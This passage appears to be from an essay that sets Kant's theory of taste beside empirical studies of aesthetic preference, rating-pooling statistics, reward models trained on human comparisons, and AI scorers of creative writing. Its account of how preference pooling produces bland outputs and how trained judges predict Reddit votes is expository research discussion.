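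| | Wrote about their studies | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Monet (1–9) | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Average rating of a cartoon of animals in a balloon (1–9) | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (average of all the women = 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The women's written reasons suggest how this happened. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons hardly ever wanted one. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a painting of water lilies. The women then rated the posters almost exactly as their reasons implied. Wilson and colleagues think the old preference came back once the poster was on the wall and nobody was asking for reasons.

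The last step is the least certain. If it is right, the women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should have been the least satisfied. They were, but the researchers reached only six of them. The whole study is small, and the difference in choices only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so repeating it could easily produce a smaller effect. The effect also seems to depend on who is judging, since giving reasons made little difference to the ratings of women who had taken more art courses. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it did not disrupt a preference in the same way.

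Ayumi Yamada's 2009 experiment supports the idea that people favour what is easy to talk about. Jarrett (2009) reports in *Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it* that 129 students saw two paintings by Piet Mondrian, the recognisable *Woods near Oele* and the abstract *New York City*. Students who first explained what they liked about the paintings tended to prefer the woods, while those who explained what they disliked tended to prefer the abstract painting. Yamada's explanation is that people have more to say about a wood, whether in praise or complaint. The reversal is good evidence for this, because a taste for one of the paintings would not reverse when the question changed. But the experiment used only one pair of paintings, so some other difference between them could be the cause.

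An article from the University of Tsukuba argues that putting a response to a work into words and sharing it can deepen a person's thinking about the work. The article offers no experiment, but it describes a different activity from the one in these studies, which don't imply that people should look at art in silence. Yamada's students had to justify a preference, whereas a critic who says that an outline rises and falls like a wave is telling people where to look.

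### Defending a choice one did not make

The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to catch people giving reasons that must be false. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few of the trials, he secretly swapped it for the other photograph. Participants noticed in at most about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this "choice blindness".

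In 2010 they repeated the trick in a supermarket with pairs of jams and teas. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and missed about half even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit.

A person who praises the earrings on the wrong face cannot be reporting what led to the choice. But participants may have trusted the experimenter and described the face in front of them, so the result doesn't show that people never know why they chose. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall step by step how they had chosen. Participants detected the switch for 80% of those choices. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson also came to think that the claims of 1977 had gone too far, and critics have objected that it is hard to devise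 clear tests of what people can observe in their own minds.

### Hidden, distorted or missing reasons

Suppose that one of Wilson's participants likes the Monet and says it is because of the blue, but the blue had nothing to do with it. There are at least three ways to explain her mistake:

1. Her reasons are hidden from her. Something else about the poster, perhaps its soft edges, made her like it, and she cannot observe this effect.
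2. Putting her reasons into words distorts them. She responds to many things at once, mentions the few she has words for, and begins to judge by those.
3. She has no reasons of the kind the researcher wants. She likes the poster because of the pleasure she takes in seeing it, and no list of its features would justify her verdict.

The experiments most strongly support distortion, because the preferences themselves changed in Wilson's and Yamada's studies. Choice blindness fits the first explanation, but the interviewer's help in Petitmengin's study suggests that some of what seems hidden is only unnoticed or forgotten.

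Kant's view predicts the third. He holds that a judgment of beauty rests on the person's own pleasure, so someone asked to name the features that prove a poster beautiful has no correct answer to give. His claim is about what the judgment rests on, not which features would predict it, so he can accept that hidden causes are also at work. He even says that people often mistake the source of their pleasure. He does not predict that giving reasons will change a preference. Still, Wilson's results suggest that the listener in §33 is fairly sensible to refuse to let the critics' rules decide whether he likes a poem, since people who let the features they could name decide for them were more likely to take home the cat poster.

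But the experiments don't favour Kant's explanation over the other two. People also gave poor reasons for liking jams and faces, where he thinks we don't demand agreement. They did the same for college courses, although there are good reasons for choosing a course, such as a clear teacher. The third explanation cannot account for that result, and whatever does might also explain the results with posters.

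An experiment could separate the third explanation from the others by looking at how people use their reasons. The experimenter would ask a participant why she finds the Monet beautiful, then show her another painting that has every feature she mentioned. If she finds the second painting dull, she might take back her reason, add an exception to it, or change her mind about one of the paintings. She would then be treating her reason as a rule for judging paintings. On Kant's view, she need not do any of these things. She could still say that the Monet is beautiful because of its blue and soft edges, and that the other painting, with the same blue and equally soft edges, is not.

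## Rating studies and what a pooled score measures

People can rate a painting without giving reasons for liking it or saying that anyone else is wrong. Researchers can measure how far these ratings agree and average them into a *pooled score*, a single number for each work. Kant would not accept that number as a judgment of beauty, since he denied that such a judgment gets its validity from a "collection of votes". What the score does measure depends on why the raters differ.

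### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose Anna and Ben both rate the first of two paintings 6 and the second 2. They have shared taste in these paintings. If Ben instead rates the first 2 and the second 6, both paintings average 4, a rating neither of them gave. Perhaps Anna and Ben have private tastes, meaning preferences that are stable but peculiar to one person, or perhaps Ben was careless. Having them both rate the paintings again a week later would help us tell, because stable preferences should produce similar ratings each time.

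In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used repeated ratings to compare shared and private taste in faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain his method and apply it to art. It divides the variance of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts:

- **Shared taste** is the variance between works. It is large if some paintings get high ratings from nearly everyone and others get low ones.
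- **Private taste** is the variance that depends on the combination of rater and work. It is large if Anna reliably loves a painting that Ben reliably dislikes.
- **The rater's general level** is the variance between people who rate everything high and people who rate everything low. They may enjoy different amounts or just use the scale differently.
- **Error** is what remains, including changes of mind from one week to the next.

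Hönekopp then calculated how much of taste is private:

private share = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

He also calculated a second version that counts how high or low a rater's scores are in general as private taste. For faces, he found that shared and private taste mattered about equally. A review, *Facial attractiveness*, attributes roughly a quarter of the total variation in ratings to each, and the other half to inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

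These shares vary with the raters and the faces. According to the same review, private taste counts for more when the raters come from different ethnic groups, or when the faces are very alike, as in a beauty contest. If most people like every face in a study, their shared taste gives them little reason to rate one face above another.

Leder and colleagues chose pictures that varied widely in appeal, to avoid overstating private taste. They had 95 women in Vienna, mostly psychology students, rate 100 men's faces and 100 little-known abstract paintings, and then do it again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

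| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's general level | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Private share of taste | 0.74 | 0.36 |

One woman's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with another's, but about 0.7 with her own ratings a week later. Most of the women had consistent tastes that differed from each other's, so carelessness can't explain why they disagreed so much.

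The remaining women rated the pictures as they thought other people would. This resembles Kant's advice in §40 to think from everyone else's standpoint, although he meant people's possible judgments more than their actual ones. For faces, their average guesses correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings of the women who judged for themselves. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64, and they guessed higher ratings than the other group gave. So people know roughly which faces others find attractive, but they are partly guessing about others' taste in abstract art.

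### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

In the first experiment in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018), different people judged faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and works of art. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives the agreement between observers as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and buildings. They again agreed more about landscapes, though they were equally consistent with themselves about both.

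The researchers also measured how much people wanted to see an image by letting them press keys rapidly to keep it on the screen for longer, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes. Vessel suggests that people agree more about faces and landscapes because these judgments are more likely to affect everyday decisions.

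If he is right, that is awkward for Kant's argument in §6 that a pleasure free of private interest must have a source that everyone shares. In these studies people agreed most about faces, where desire is hardest to exclude, and least about art. But Kant can reply that agreement is different from a claim *to* agreement. The good host of §7 can please all his guests, but his rules are "general only, not universal". If agreement about faces rose from 66% to 99%, a host could safely hang portraits of the most popular faces, but he would still have no complaint against a guest who found them ugly.

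Kant takes agreement more seriously in §17, where he treats the agreement of all ages and nations about certain objects as a sign, though a weak one, that taste has grounds everyone shares. The figure of 8% for art does not show that this sign is missing, because Kant is thinking of a few works that people have admired for centuries, and most works of art are not among them. Famous works are hard to use as evidence because people learn to admire them. Unknown paintings avoid this problem, but nobody can say yet what later ages will think of them.

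Other studies confirm that private taste accounts for much of what people prefer. Medical News Today reports that Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer, whose online test of preferences for faces drew more than 35,000 people, estimated that any one person agrees with others about half the time. *Warm, lively, rough?* found that people who knew more about art agreed no more than others did when applying words critics use for the effects of artworks. People did agree about whether a whole picture was warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not about most other words. These words describe a picture rather than judge it, so experts might disagree about whether a picture is lively and still agree that it is beautiful, although critics usually support their verdicts with descriptions like these.

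An average rating can hide disagreement. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found two sets of four pictures with almost the same average beauty rating, between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Most people rated the pictures in the first set, a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house, near the middle. The second set showed a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef. Many people rated these very low and many others rated them high, so the ratings for most of these four had two peaks with a dip between them. A score of 3.5 describes the usual response to the farm fairly well, but for the bull terrier it falls between the ratings of people who like the picture and those of people who don't.

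### The normal idea

Kant himself described a kind of averaging in §17. The mind superimposes the images of, say, a thousand men to form a figure he calls the "normal idea." He adds that one could reach the same result mechanically by averaging the men's heights and breadths, then doing the same for the head, the nose and so on.

Kant's normal idea is an average of the men a person has seen, not of anyone's ratings of them, so he expects people in Africa, China and Europe to form different normal ideas. The same would go for horses, or for dogs of a particular breed.

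Kant calls a figure that matches the normal idea merely "academically correct". In a footnote he says that a perfectly regular face, of the sort a painter might want as a model, usually conveys nothing, because it shows what people in general look like and nothing of the person who has it. He adds, citing only "experience", that people with such faces tend to have mediocre minds. To meet the full ideal of human beauty, the figure must also express moral qualities such as kindness or strength.

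### Composite faces

Researchers can now make the image Kant imagined. FaceLab's *The 'Averageness Hypothesis' of attractiveness* explains that a computer first warps each photograph to the group's average shape and then blends the photographs, which gives a sharper picture than Francis Galton's older methods did.

If Kant is right, such a face should be inoffensive but dull. But in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) averaged photographs of men and of women, and in all six samples adults rated the composites more attractive than almost all the faces that went into them. The more faces a composite contained, the more attractive people found it. Blending also smooths the skin and evens out the two sides of a face, but *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* reports that averageness still has an effect when researchers control for both.

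A composite can be more attractive than most faces without being the most attractive face possible. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, averaged a whole sample of faces and then averaged only the attractive ones. People preferred the second average, and they liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences in shape from the first. Japanese and Caucasian observers had the same preferences.

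The effect of exaggerating a face depends on which features are exaggerated. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* found that faces became more attractive as a computer moved them towards the average, and that caricatures were not attractive. A caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about a face, such as a very long chin, while Perrett and colleagues exaggerated only what the attractive faces had in common.

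In *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness*, DeBruine, Jones and colleagues (2007) used another method to test whether being attractive is just a matter of being close to average. After looking at one type of face for a while, people find similar faces more normal and also more attractive. If attractiveness were only closeness to the average, the two judgments should always change together. In five experiments, judgments of normality changed in the usual way, but judgments of attractiveness followed a very different pattern. DeBruine and colleagues conclude that some features are especially attractive although they are not average.

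Averageness also matters less in ordinary photographs than in composites. In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), 400 people rated unaltered photographs of 50 men or 50 women. Ratings were only about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation that a face's shape was from the average.

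These results support Kant's view that being average does not make a figure the most beautiful. They fit less well with his remark that regular faces convey nothing, since people enjoy looking at composites. They may also conflict with his claim that the normal idea is an indispensable condition of beauty, because Perrett's exaggerated faces departed from the average and were rated more attractive as a result. Kant could say that small departures do not violate the norm, but he does not say how large a departure must be to violate it.

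His claim that the norm depends on whom one has seen has some support. *Facial averageness and attractiveness in an isolated population of hunter-gatherers* (Apicella, Little and Marlowe, 2007) reports that the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who had seen few Europeans, had no significant preference for more average European faces. Western observers, who had seen both Hadza and European faces, preferred more average faces of both kinds. But *Attractiveness of Composite Faces* (1995) found that students in China, Nigeria and India preferred composites of white New Zealanders to the individual faces. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* found that people in Vietnam, South Africa and Colombia rated European women with less average faces lower, much as Europeans did. The paper's explanation is that these people have seen enough European faces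 to know what is usual. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with a measure of how many they had seen.

In all these studies, people judged how attractive a face was, and Kant would suspect that desire influenced their answers. The studies test his account of the average figure better than his account of beauty.

### Four poems

A composite face may belong to nobody, and a pooled score may match nobody's verdict. Suppose 90 people rate four poems from 1 to 9. They fall into three groups of 30, each with its own favourite:

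| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Readers who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.67 | 30 |
| Poem B | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.67 | 30 |
| Poem C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 | 30 |
| Poem D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Poem D has the highest mean, though nobody ranks it first. It also wins if the readers vote on two poems at a time. The 30 readers in group 1 prefer poem A to D, but the 60 in the other groups prefer D. D also beats B and C by 60 votes to 30.

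D may well be the right choice for some purposes, such as a railway poster with room for one poem. It would please every passenger fairly well, while A would appeal to only a third of them. The good host plans a menu the same way. But none of the 90 readers would call D the most beautiful of the four poems.

Researchers often collect choices between two works instead of ratings, because people find it easier to say which of two poems they prefer than to decide between a 6 and a 7. They then need a way to turn the choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each poem a score *s* and assumes that

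P(D is preferred to A) = e^(s_D) / (e^(s_D) + e^(s_A))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If D's score is higher, readers are more likely to choose D. Dividing this probability by the probability that they choose A gives the odds in favour of D, which depend only on the gap between the scores:

odds = e^(s_D − s_A)

Here the odds are 60 to 30, or 2, so the gap is ln 2, about 0.69. When the readers compare A with B, group 1 chooses A and group 2 chooses B. Group 3 has no preference, so we assume it splits evenly, which makes the result a tie and the gap zero. We can therefore give A, B and C a score of 0 and D a score of 0.69, and the model will reproduce all six contests exactly.

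However, the model matches the totals while misdescribing the readers. It gives each reader a two-in-three chance of preferring D to A, but 60 readers always prefer D and 30 always prefer A. The totals alone can't distinguish these 90 readers from 90 others who had no settled preference and leaned towards D.

### What a reward model learns

AI companies use the same formula to train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. The reward model scores each response, including any poems, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

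Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when people's choices depend on something it has no information about. They call this "hidden context". For the four poems, the hidden context is the group each reader belongs to. They proved that the model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. A poem's Borda count is the average probability that a reader prefers it to another poem in the set. For D this is 2/3. A ties with B and C and has a one-in-three chance against D, so its average is

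(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on only a small sample of comparisons and have to generalise to new requests, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. Suppose every reader now gives poem D a 5 instead of a 7. Its mean falls to 5, below the 5.67 of the others. But readers who rated A at 4 still prefer D, so D still wins every contest by 60 to 30 and its Bradley–Terry score is still 0.69. The choices are the same in both cases, so no method could recover the average ratings from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem is general.

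Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Of three equally sized groups of users, one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries would satisfy users more on average, but the Borda count puts medium ones first, a result Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". They also show that *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, leads to the same ranking.

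The rule can also override a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If a colour gets a point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because nobody ranks it last, although most people prefer blue.

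A response's rank can also depend on what people compared it with. Shirali and colleagues describe a case with three responses in which the winner changes when the third makes up 4% of the alternatives instead of 2%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Kant would find this especially strange in a measure of beauty, because he says in §9 that the perception behind a judgment of beauty is single and "independent of comparison" with others.

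*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of pooling helps to explain why chatbots can seem like "the safe average". A chatbot trained on our 90 readers' choices would learn to write poems like D, so each reader would get poems they rate a 7, never a 9. Pooling is a plausible cause of bland writing, but developers also train chatbots to be cautious, and the argument does not show how much each contributes.

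Pooling does not cause this harm when the differences between people are random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context disturbs the value of every response in the same random way, then, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks responses as average ratings would. Pooling is a problem for the four poems because the disagreement about them has a pattern.

### Keeping raters apart

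Several newer methods try to preserve the pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one, and a wide range is a sign that people may be judging the response differently. They tried it on a set of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they trained the model on each half separately, differences between the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. When they combined the halves, without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict.

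It could not reliably find the three groups of poetry readers, though, because a single score for each poem already accounts for the results of every comparison between two poems. To find the groups, we would have to ask a different question, such as which of A, B and D each reader thinks is best. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives D twice the chance of A or B, so it predicts that D will get 45 of the 90 votes. D would actually get 30, because group 1 would choose A, group 2 would choose B and only group 3 would choose D. If the readers chose among all four poems, the model would predict 36 votes for D, but D would get none. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such comparisons among three options are necessary when nobody has recorded how the raters differ.

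Another approach is to record who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues show that if each comparison comes with just one other by the same person, they can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. If every type of user answers every comparison, a direct method can in principle learn what is best on average, but they proved that it can use only the comparisons on which all the types agree. If our readers chose consistently, they would not all agree about any two of the four poems, so the method would have nothing to learn from. Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers who want to use all the data must train separate reward models for different people, which costs more.

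Some methods learn a few typical tastes and describe each person as a mixture of them, so they can predict the rest of a new reader's choices after seeing only a few.

Improving the voting rule is different from using separate models. *Jackpot!* proposes replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*, which picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority vote. In the colour example, this rule always picks blue, which beats each of the others by three to two. But it would still pick poem D, which also beats every rival. As long as the system must produce one winner for everyone, the readers who love A, B and C will not get the poem they love.

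With separate models, a system can recommend A to group 1, B to group 2 and C to group 3, and every reader is better off. On Kant's view, however, these recommendations are not judgments about beauty. He thinks it ridiculous to call a poem "beautiful for me", and "beautiful for group 1" has the same problem. The system treats poems as Kant treats wine, as a matter of personal liking. That may be enough for a recommendation. But if a reader in group 1 thinks that everyone ought to love A, neither her personal score for A nor its pooled score records that claim.

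### The case for pooling

Pooling ratings removes private preferences, which may be what a judgment of beauty ought to leave out. Kant's advice to set aside the limits of one's own standpoint is hard to follow, but averaging people's ratings partly achieves the same result. If I like a poem because it mentions my home town, and you dislike it because you had to learn it at school, our biases largely cancel out.

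A standard formula shows how quickly averaging works. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* people's ratings is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability here means roughly the correlation we should expect between the average rating of *n* people and the average of another *n* people of the same kind. In Leder's study, *r* was about 0.2 for abstract paintings, so one woman's ratings are a poor guide to what the next woman will like. But for 47 women, about half of those who took part, the formula gives 0.92, the figure Leder and colleagues report. Another 47 students like them would produce nearly the same ranking of the paintings.

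Leder and colleagues warn that people often misread this figure as a measure of agreement. The women agreed very little about the paintings. The ranking is stable because their ratings share a small common element, and averaging cancels out everything else.

A defender of pooling could say that this shared element is our best evidence of what Kant was looking for, because a pleasure that comes from capacities everyone has should remain when private influences cancel out.

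Averaging cancels only influences that differ between raters, which weakens this argument. If all 47 students learned at school to admire a certain style, their average rating will reflect that learning as much as it would reflect free play. Chamberlain describes a study in which both adults and four-year-olds looked more at symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. This suggests that even such a widespread taste may come from experience. A whole group can also share a desire, as may happen when heterosexual women rate men's faces.

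Raters with different backgrounds reduce this problem. Japanese and Caucasian observers preferred the same faces, which means more than it would if they had all grown up in one town. Kant therefore has good reason to mention all ages and nations. But no study can include future ages, and people in distant countries now watch many of the same films.

Averaging can also hide a response that other readers might come to share. Suppose that five of our 90 readers notice that the last line of a poem changes the meaning of everything before it, and they love the poem for that. The other 85 miss it and are bored. The five would give the same high ratings a week later, so the statistics would count their response as private taste, along with a liking for poems that mention one's home town. The low average reflects what readers have noticed so far, and it would rise if a critic pointed out the last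 line and persuaded the others.

Typical taste also doesn't show that a person has judged carefully. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* found that genes had only a small effect on which images people preferred but a substantial effect on how close their preferences were to the group's. Someone whose ratings always match the average may have considered everyone's standpoint, as Kant advises, or may just have been born with typical tastes.

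### What the number can stand for

On Kant's view, a pooled score can support a generalisation such as "Readers like these usually enjoy this poem". An editor who has never read the poem can rely on this generalisation, but can apply it confidently only to people who resemble the raters. The score should come with some measure of how much the raters disagreed, since two items can have the same average even if raters mostly agreed about one and were divided over the other.

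The score cannot show that a reader who dislikes the poem is wrong, or how many raters were making judgments of beauty. Leder and colleagues asked how much people *liked* a painting, and people can like a painting for its colours, or because it reminds them of a holiday. Pombo and colleagues asked how much beauty people felt, which is closer to what Kant had in mind, but a rating of 7 does not record whether the rater thinks others ought to feel it too.

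Poem D's pooled score doesn't settle whether the poem is good. D may be mediocre and owe its score to offending nobody, like Kant's academically correct figure. But it is also the only one of the four poems that all 90 readers enjoyed, which counts in its favor if agreement is any sign of a shared ground. The 30 readers who gave poem A a 9 may have grown up by the sea and love any poem about it, or they may be the only ones who have read A properly. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, so someone has to read the poems to choose between them.

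## Whether a trained scorer can state the grounds of its verdicts

Reading poems takes time, so developers often use models instead of people to judge writing. A trained scorer is a model fitted to human ratings or choices to score works nobody has rated. Some scorers only give a number or pick the better of two texts, while others also write a paragraph of reasons that reads much like a critic's. Whether that paragraph states the grounds of the verdict depends on what counts as stating them.

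### Predictors, rules and pointers

Suppose a scorer compares two stories about a lighthouse keeper. It picks the one in which he counts eleven ships in the first paragraph and only ten in the last. Someone who asks for the grounds of this verdict might want any of three things:

- **A list of predictors**, meaning features that help to forecast the score. Perhaps stories with surprising endings usually get higher scores.
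- **A rule** from which the score follows. A surprising ending might earn three points and a clear plot two, with the higher total winning.
- **A pointer** to something in the story that a reader can then notice and respond to, such as "Compare the two counts of the ships".

Kant accepts that taste follows psychological rules, so he has no objection to lists of predictors, and he also wants critics to offer pointers. But something that predicts a verdict need not be a ground for it, and he denies that any rule can prove a story beautiful.

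In one sense a trained scorer always follows a rule, because it computes its score from the story's text by a long series of calculations. Someone with enough patience could work through them and confirm the result, but this would prove only that the story gets a certain score, not that it is beautiful.

### A generalisation from other people's verdicts

A scorer's verdict on the lighthouse story is closer to "Roses in general are beautiful" than to a judgment of beauty, because it generalises from other people's verdicts. Developers adjust the scorer until it reproduces many choices readers have made, and it then extends the pattern to a new story. Its verdict amounts to "Readers usually prefer stories like this one to stories like that one".

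Nobody can say exactly what makes a story "like this one" to a trained scorer, whereas anyone can say what a rose is. The pattern lies in millions or billions of numbers and may match no concept that people have. Even if it matches none, the scorer's verdict is not a judgment of beauty. A judgment of beauty applies no concept, but it also has to rest on the judge's own pleasure in the story, and the scorer's verdict rests on other people's choices.

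Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *LitBench* about the scorers they trained. They say that judging writing depends on emotion and shared experience, which language models lack, and that models have "aggregated human preferences" instead. They also tried out instructions for general chatbots acting as judges. In some versions they asked which of two stories was better, and in others which would get more votes on Reddit. They chose between the versions by how well the verdicts matched readers' votes. That is sensible if the aim is prediction, but for Kant the two questions are different, and a person could answer the one about votes without having enjoyed either story.

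### Predicting readers' votes

Fein and colleagues took their stories from a Reddit forum where one person posts a prompt, others answer it with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as the better. Votes also depend on luck and timing, so they dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose totals were close. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

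The training set had 43,827 pairs, all from before 2023, and the test set had 2,480 later pairs. Guessing would pick the winner half the time. The best trained scorers picked it 78% of the time, and the best general chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked it 73% of the time. Small open models without special training were right 56–60% of the time.

Without such precautions, a scorer can easily learn the wrong thing. When Fein and colleagues trained a small scorer on many more pairs without balancing the stories' lengths, it got only 70% right on the test and strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. Length had predicted the votes in its training data, but few people would give length as a reason for calling a story beautiful.

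Fein and colleagues next tested whether a scorer trained on human stories could judge machine-written ones. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the stories the scorer rated highest and lowest for each prompt. They preferred the higher-rated story 57% of the time and the lower-rated one 41%. That is better than chance, but a small margin for stories from opposite ends of the scorer's ranking. Perhaps the stories were too similar for readers to have a strong preference.

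The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves to find out what made stories win. Winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. In one, a tyrant queen won over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, and one had too many characters for its length. These traits are useful predictors, but they don't give a rule, because plenty of bad stories end with a twist.

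### Judging style without mistakes

A scorer might do well by spotting bad grammar and muddled plots, without detecting anything that makes a competent story good. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tried to rule this out. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from poems to advertisements, and the researchers discarded texts with serious errors. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, the ratings differed by at least a point, and the texts did not differ too much in length. This produced 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

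Four scorers that only give each text a number picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. That average is approximate because two of the scorers have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. Yet scorers can reach 95% on an older benchmark whose tasks mostly have objective answers. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that current methods mainly teach scorers to detect errors.

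Kant would recognise the distinction, since he thinks every art has a mechanical part that follows rules. But the result leaves open whether scorers can learn to predict preferences about style. These four had not been trained on the benchmark's kind of comparison, and one was built for mathematics. Fein and colleagues' scorers, which had been trained on tens of thousands of pairs of stories, did much better. So skill at finding mistakes does not seem to carry over to style, though training on style itself may help.

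The same model could also do well in one genre and badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, agreed with the annotators on 80% of pairs of English poems but only 35% of pairs of scripts. *Beyond Correctness* takes such differences as a sign that models rely on genre-specific shortcuts. Some of the variation must be chance, however, because poetry and scripts are each a single category of only 20–40 pairs. On 25 pairs, a judge that guessed would score at least ten points above or below 50% about two times in five.

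### Whether writing out reasons makes a scorer more accurate

The two studies seem to disagree about whether written reasoning makes scorers more accurate. *Beyond Correctness* reports that scorers that write out their reasoning before choosing reach 81.8% accuracy, far above the others. Fein and colleagues found that adding written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the 81.8% figure is one scorer's result in English. The same scorer got 73.3% in Chinese, and the two others that wrote out their reasoning got between 50% and 63%. Among the 14 general models the study used as judges, those built to reason did no better than the rest.

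How a scorer learns to reason probably explains more. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations and trained their scorer to imitate them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasoning it writes. A small judge was right 60% of the time before training and 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning. With reinforcement learning, it reached 83.2%.

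| | Verdicts to match | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit votes | 78% | 72%, imitating GPT-4.1 |
| *Beyond Correctness*, English pairs | Annotators' ratings | 47–63% | 57–82% |
| Raychev and colleagues, small judge | A larger model's choices | Lower than with reinforced reasoning | 64.7% by imitation, 83.2% by reinforcement |

So written reasoning can make a scorer more accurate, but copying another model's explanations is a poor way to improve it. The evidence has two weaknesses. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the "right" verdicts came from a larger model that matched Reddit votes 79% of the time, so the 83.2% measures agreement with that model, not with people. The three reasoning scorers in *Beyond Correctness* belong to the same family but range from 50% to 82%, so something besides the general method must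 also matter.

### When a writer learns from the scorer

A scorer that predicts readers' choices well can still be bad for training a model to write. Raychev and colleagues repeatedly had a model write two stories for each prompt, let a judge pick one, and trained the model towards that choice. Some judges wrote out their reasoning, and others only gave an answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the model trained with an answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating.

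The large model that did the rating was an answer-only judge, which may have biased the result. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the answer-only judge's writer 42 times, about as often as expected by chance. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the harm.

The stories themselves are better evidence. In one comparison, 94% of the stories by the higher-rated writer at its peak began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot tire of an opening, but a reader would be sick of it by the tenth story. Kant similarly expected a viewer to tire of the regular rows in Marsden's pepper garden.

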